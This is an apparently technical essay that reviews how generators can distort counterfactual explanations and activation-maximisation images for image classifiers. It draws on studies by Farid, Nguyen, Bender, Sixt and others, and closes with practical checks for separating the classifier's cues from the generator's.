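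A common score counts how many attributes change besides the intended one, and treats fewer as better. Farid and colleagues point out that this score can't show whether the extra changes come from the classifier or the generator, because a classifier that uses beards should produce counterfactuals with beards. One has to add the beard alone and check whether the classifier's output changes, as with the glasses that appear whenever a face ages.

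In DVCE, the second, adversarially trained classifier also shapes the picture. Farid and colleagues generated 100 images and found that the angle between its gradient and that of the classifier being explained exceeded 60 degrees about 98% of the time. At such angles, with a threshold of 30 degrees, DVCE follows a mixture of the explained classifier's gradient, with a weight of cos 30° = 0.87, and the perpendicular part of the other gradient, with a weight of sin 30° = 0.5. Despite the explained classifier's larger weight, leaving it out gave much the same pictures in their examples.

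### Testing the prior against the unit

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the coherent objects in their activation maximisation images came from the network or from the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. For the first network, they altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rearranging the quarters at random. For the second, they swapped the colour channels, and for the third, they blurred the photographs.

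They then searched for each unit's preferred image with the same generator as before. The images for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects in natural colours, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail. So the generator can produce unnatural images when they strongly activate a unit, and the coherence, colour and detail of the images do not come from the generator alone.

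But the first network had to tell cut-up robins from intact ones, so its units had to respond to the arrangement of the parts. An ordinary network doesn't have to make this distinction. If its robin unit only adds up beaks, wings and feathers wherever they appear, the generator may still assemble them into a whole bird, because it was trained on photographs of whole birds. To test whether an ordinary unit responds to the arrangement, one could cut up photographs of robins and measure how far its activation falls.

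Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the generator was why the images for "school bus" often showed only part of a bus. They found that only 2% of the training photographs gave a standard view of the whole vehicle, and moved these into a separate class. For one unit in a network trained on the new classes, the generator produced images of entire buses, with wheels and windows, which showed that it could already draw whole buses.

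### Fine detail that the decoder replaces

In a latent diffusion model, the decoder fills in the fine detail. A classifier may use this detail, even though Farid and colleagues call it unimportant, as it usually is to a person looking at the picture.

The decoder also alters detail that doesn't need to change. On ImageNet, the total pixel difference between original and counterfactual was 12,375 for Farid and colleagues' main method and 6,453 for DVCE, which runs diffusion directly on pixels. They attribute the larger difference to the decoder.

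This can corrupt an explanation in two ways. If the classifier relies on a faint stripe pattern from a scanner, the decoder may remove the stripes and lower the class score before the search has changed anything. A viewer would then attribute the drop to whatever visible change came next. If the decoder cannot draw the stripes, the search must flip the prediction some other way, so the explanation shows a secondary cue and omits the main one.

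### Adversarial changes inside the latent space

Farid and colleagues searched an autoencoder's codes directly and produced only imperceptible changes, which shows that a latent space can contain adversarial examples. A related failure can occur even when the codes are short. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) searched the codes of a VAE for handwritten digits until a classifier was at least 99% confident in the target class. One search ended at a symbol that resembled no digit, but the classifier labelled it a 1.

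Their explanation is that the VAE compresses the regions between classes. Imagine that images lie on a line, with all real 5s between 0 and 1, all real 1s between 9 and 10, and nothing in between. The VAE might use 45% of its latent space for each digit and squeeze the gap into the remaining 10%. A given step in latent space then moves the image 36 times as far in the gap as among the digits, so the same slope in the classifier's output along the line becomes 36 times as steep in latent space if it lies in the gap. The training data don't determine where in the gap the classifier switches from 5 to 1. If it switches at 2, a search that starts from a 5 will reach full confidence there and stop, far from any real 1.

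Averaging the objective over 50 classifiers helped only slightly, if at all. Theobald and colleagues got better counterfactuals by training new classifiers directly on the codes, which smoothed the transition. Their method therefore explains the new classifiers and can't be used to inspect an existing one.

The latent space can also have no gap where the data do. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) demonstrates this with points on a curved sheet that has a hole in the middle. Ordinary gradient steps in the latent space of a VAE or a normalising flow led straight across the hole, because neither the Euclidean distance between codes nor the classifier registers that it is there. The paper therefore measures distance with

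M(z) = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

where J_μ and J_σ contain the derivatives of the decoder's average output μ(z) and of its uncertainty σ(z). The paper's decoder has an uncertainty that grows away from the training codes. Each step follows M⁻¹ times the latent gradient.

Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the hole lies ahead in the first direction. If μ changes at a rate of 1 in both directions and σ rises at a rate of 10 towards the hole, the diagonal entries of M are 1 + 10² = 101 and 1. The step then points along (0.01, 1), which leads around the hole.

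The paper also tested the correction on census records. After 100 steps without further constraints, counterfactuals from ordinary latent steps were on average 0.33 from the nearest training record and flipped 99% of the predictions. Those from corrected steps were 0.06 away on average and flipped 96%. Staying close to the data takes more steps, since after 50 steps the corrected search had flipped only 70% of the predictions, against 99% for the ordinary one. The experiments did not include images.

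A counterfactual can mislead even when the search for it stays on the data manifold. Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's output has small irregularities along the manifold too, and a search for the nearest input that changes the label will tend to find them. For example, a slight change in lighting might cross one of these irregularities and change the label from "smiling" to "not smiling", even though lighting has no consistent effect on the classifier.

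### What a text prompt leaves out

Using a text prompt to generate images for a unit loses information about the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 15 for curves in a narrow range covering a twelfth of all orientations, and 0 for other curves. If the prompt "a curve" produces every orientation equally often, the average activation is only 1.25. The generator also has to fill in the colour, the background and everything else the prompt doesn't mention, and people may mistake these details for features that activate the unit.

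Zhou and colleagues report a failure of this kind. DEXTER, which searches for actual words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature of a DINOv3 network, where the other methods reached about 15. They attribute this to the limits of language, but the feature seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, which are easy enough to name, and they also describe DEXTER's search as unstable. DiffExplainer, which adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt instead of searching for words, reached 16.53. A text-to-image model could evidently draw the feature, so either DEXTER failed to find the right words or no words could express the feature.

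### How to score a counterfactual

Researchers usually score counterfactuals by flip rate, closeness to the original and realism. An ordinary adversarial example scores very well on all three, but it doesn't show a person anything about what the classifier uses.

The scores also depend on one another. In Farid and colleagues' comparison with an earlier method, a measure of similarity to the original had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the flip rate, so the more an image resembled the original, the less often the prediction changed. Rewarding similarity can also favour the worse explanation. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to scattered pixels may flip the prediction. Bender and colleagues prefer a clear change to the mouth and nothing else.

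They propose two further tests. In the first, they train a second network, starting from different initial weights, to imitate the classifier, and count how many of the flips also occur in the imitation. The second is the repair by a simulated user described above. They applied both tests to their own method, SCE, and to three earlier diffusion methods. One classifier had learned to associate smiles with a copyright-like tag in the corner, and another judged whether tissue was malignant partly by which hospital it came from.

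| Classifier | Method | Predictions flipped | Flips confirmed by the imitation | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, with tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.25% |
| | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 22.0% |

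On tissue images, SCE repaired the classifier best even though it flipped the fewest predictions. DiME left the classifier with more errors than before, yet ranking the methods by flip rate alone would have put it first and SCE last.

SCE also follows the gradients of an imitation of the classifier, so the confirmation test favours it for the same reason as in Zeid and Bender's comparison. The repair test is more convincing because it measures a practical benefit, but its simulated user already knows the correct answers. A person looking at the same images might not notice the tag.

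### A comparison with plain images

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people find out what a classifier uses. They invented two animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In ambiguous cases, the animal's colour gave a further clue to its class. The shape of the blocks varied with the legs but added no information.

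Because a program drew the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure its true effect on the classifier. They also measured how much of the change in the logit a straight-line relationship with the attribute explained, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Change in logit explained |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
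| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Bending the body flipped almost as many predictions as changing the blocks did, but in no consistent direction. We would therefore learn little about the classifier from a single counterfactual in which the body bends.

The classifier was an invertible network, which computes a code z from the image and then the logit w·z + b. Adding αw to the code raises the logit by exactly α w·w, and running the network backwards turns the new code into an image. This is a favourable setting for counterfactuals because there is no separate generator whose biases could mix with the classifier's.

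In the main study, 240 participants judged which attributes were relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw a grid of 50 images sorted into five columns by the classifier's logit, and a third saw automatically discovered concepts. Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall, although they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The concepts did worse than the grid.

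A new method should therefore have to beat a grid of sorted photographs, which takes little effort to make and contains no generated content. But the grid shows everything that varies with the logit, so rounder blocks would collect on the Stretchy side even if the classifier used only the legs. A counterfactual can separate the effect of the blocks' shape from that of the legs, provided that the generator doesn't change them together.

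### Practical checks

The simplest check is to repeat the search with another generator, as Wang and Ponce did for neurons in the visual cortex. If a beard appears with only one of the generators, it probably isn't essential to the prediction. The second generator should have different training data, since two models trained on the same photographs may share gaps and associations. One can also keep the generator and replace the predictor, for example with one trained on another task. Anything that stays in the picture is then more likely to come from the generator.

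Before changing a code, one should pass the unchanged reconstruction through the predictor. Suppose the "greyhound" logit is 2.0 for the photograph, 0.5 for its reconstruction and −0.5 for the counterfactual. The reconstruction then accounts for 1.5 of the total drop of 2.5, and the change to the code accounts for only 1.0. A reconstruction can look excellent and still fail this check, so a small pixel error is not enough.

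Finally, one should test the suspected attribute on real images. Farid and colleagues first tried to confirm their findings about bald eagles, spoons and sandals with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, but it often failed to follow them. They then collected photographs from the internet, which confirmed that the network has trouble with young eagles. However, young eagles differ from adults in more than head colour. Covering the white heads in photographs of adults, and an equally large patch of plumage for comparison, would test whether the head itself matters.
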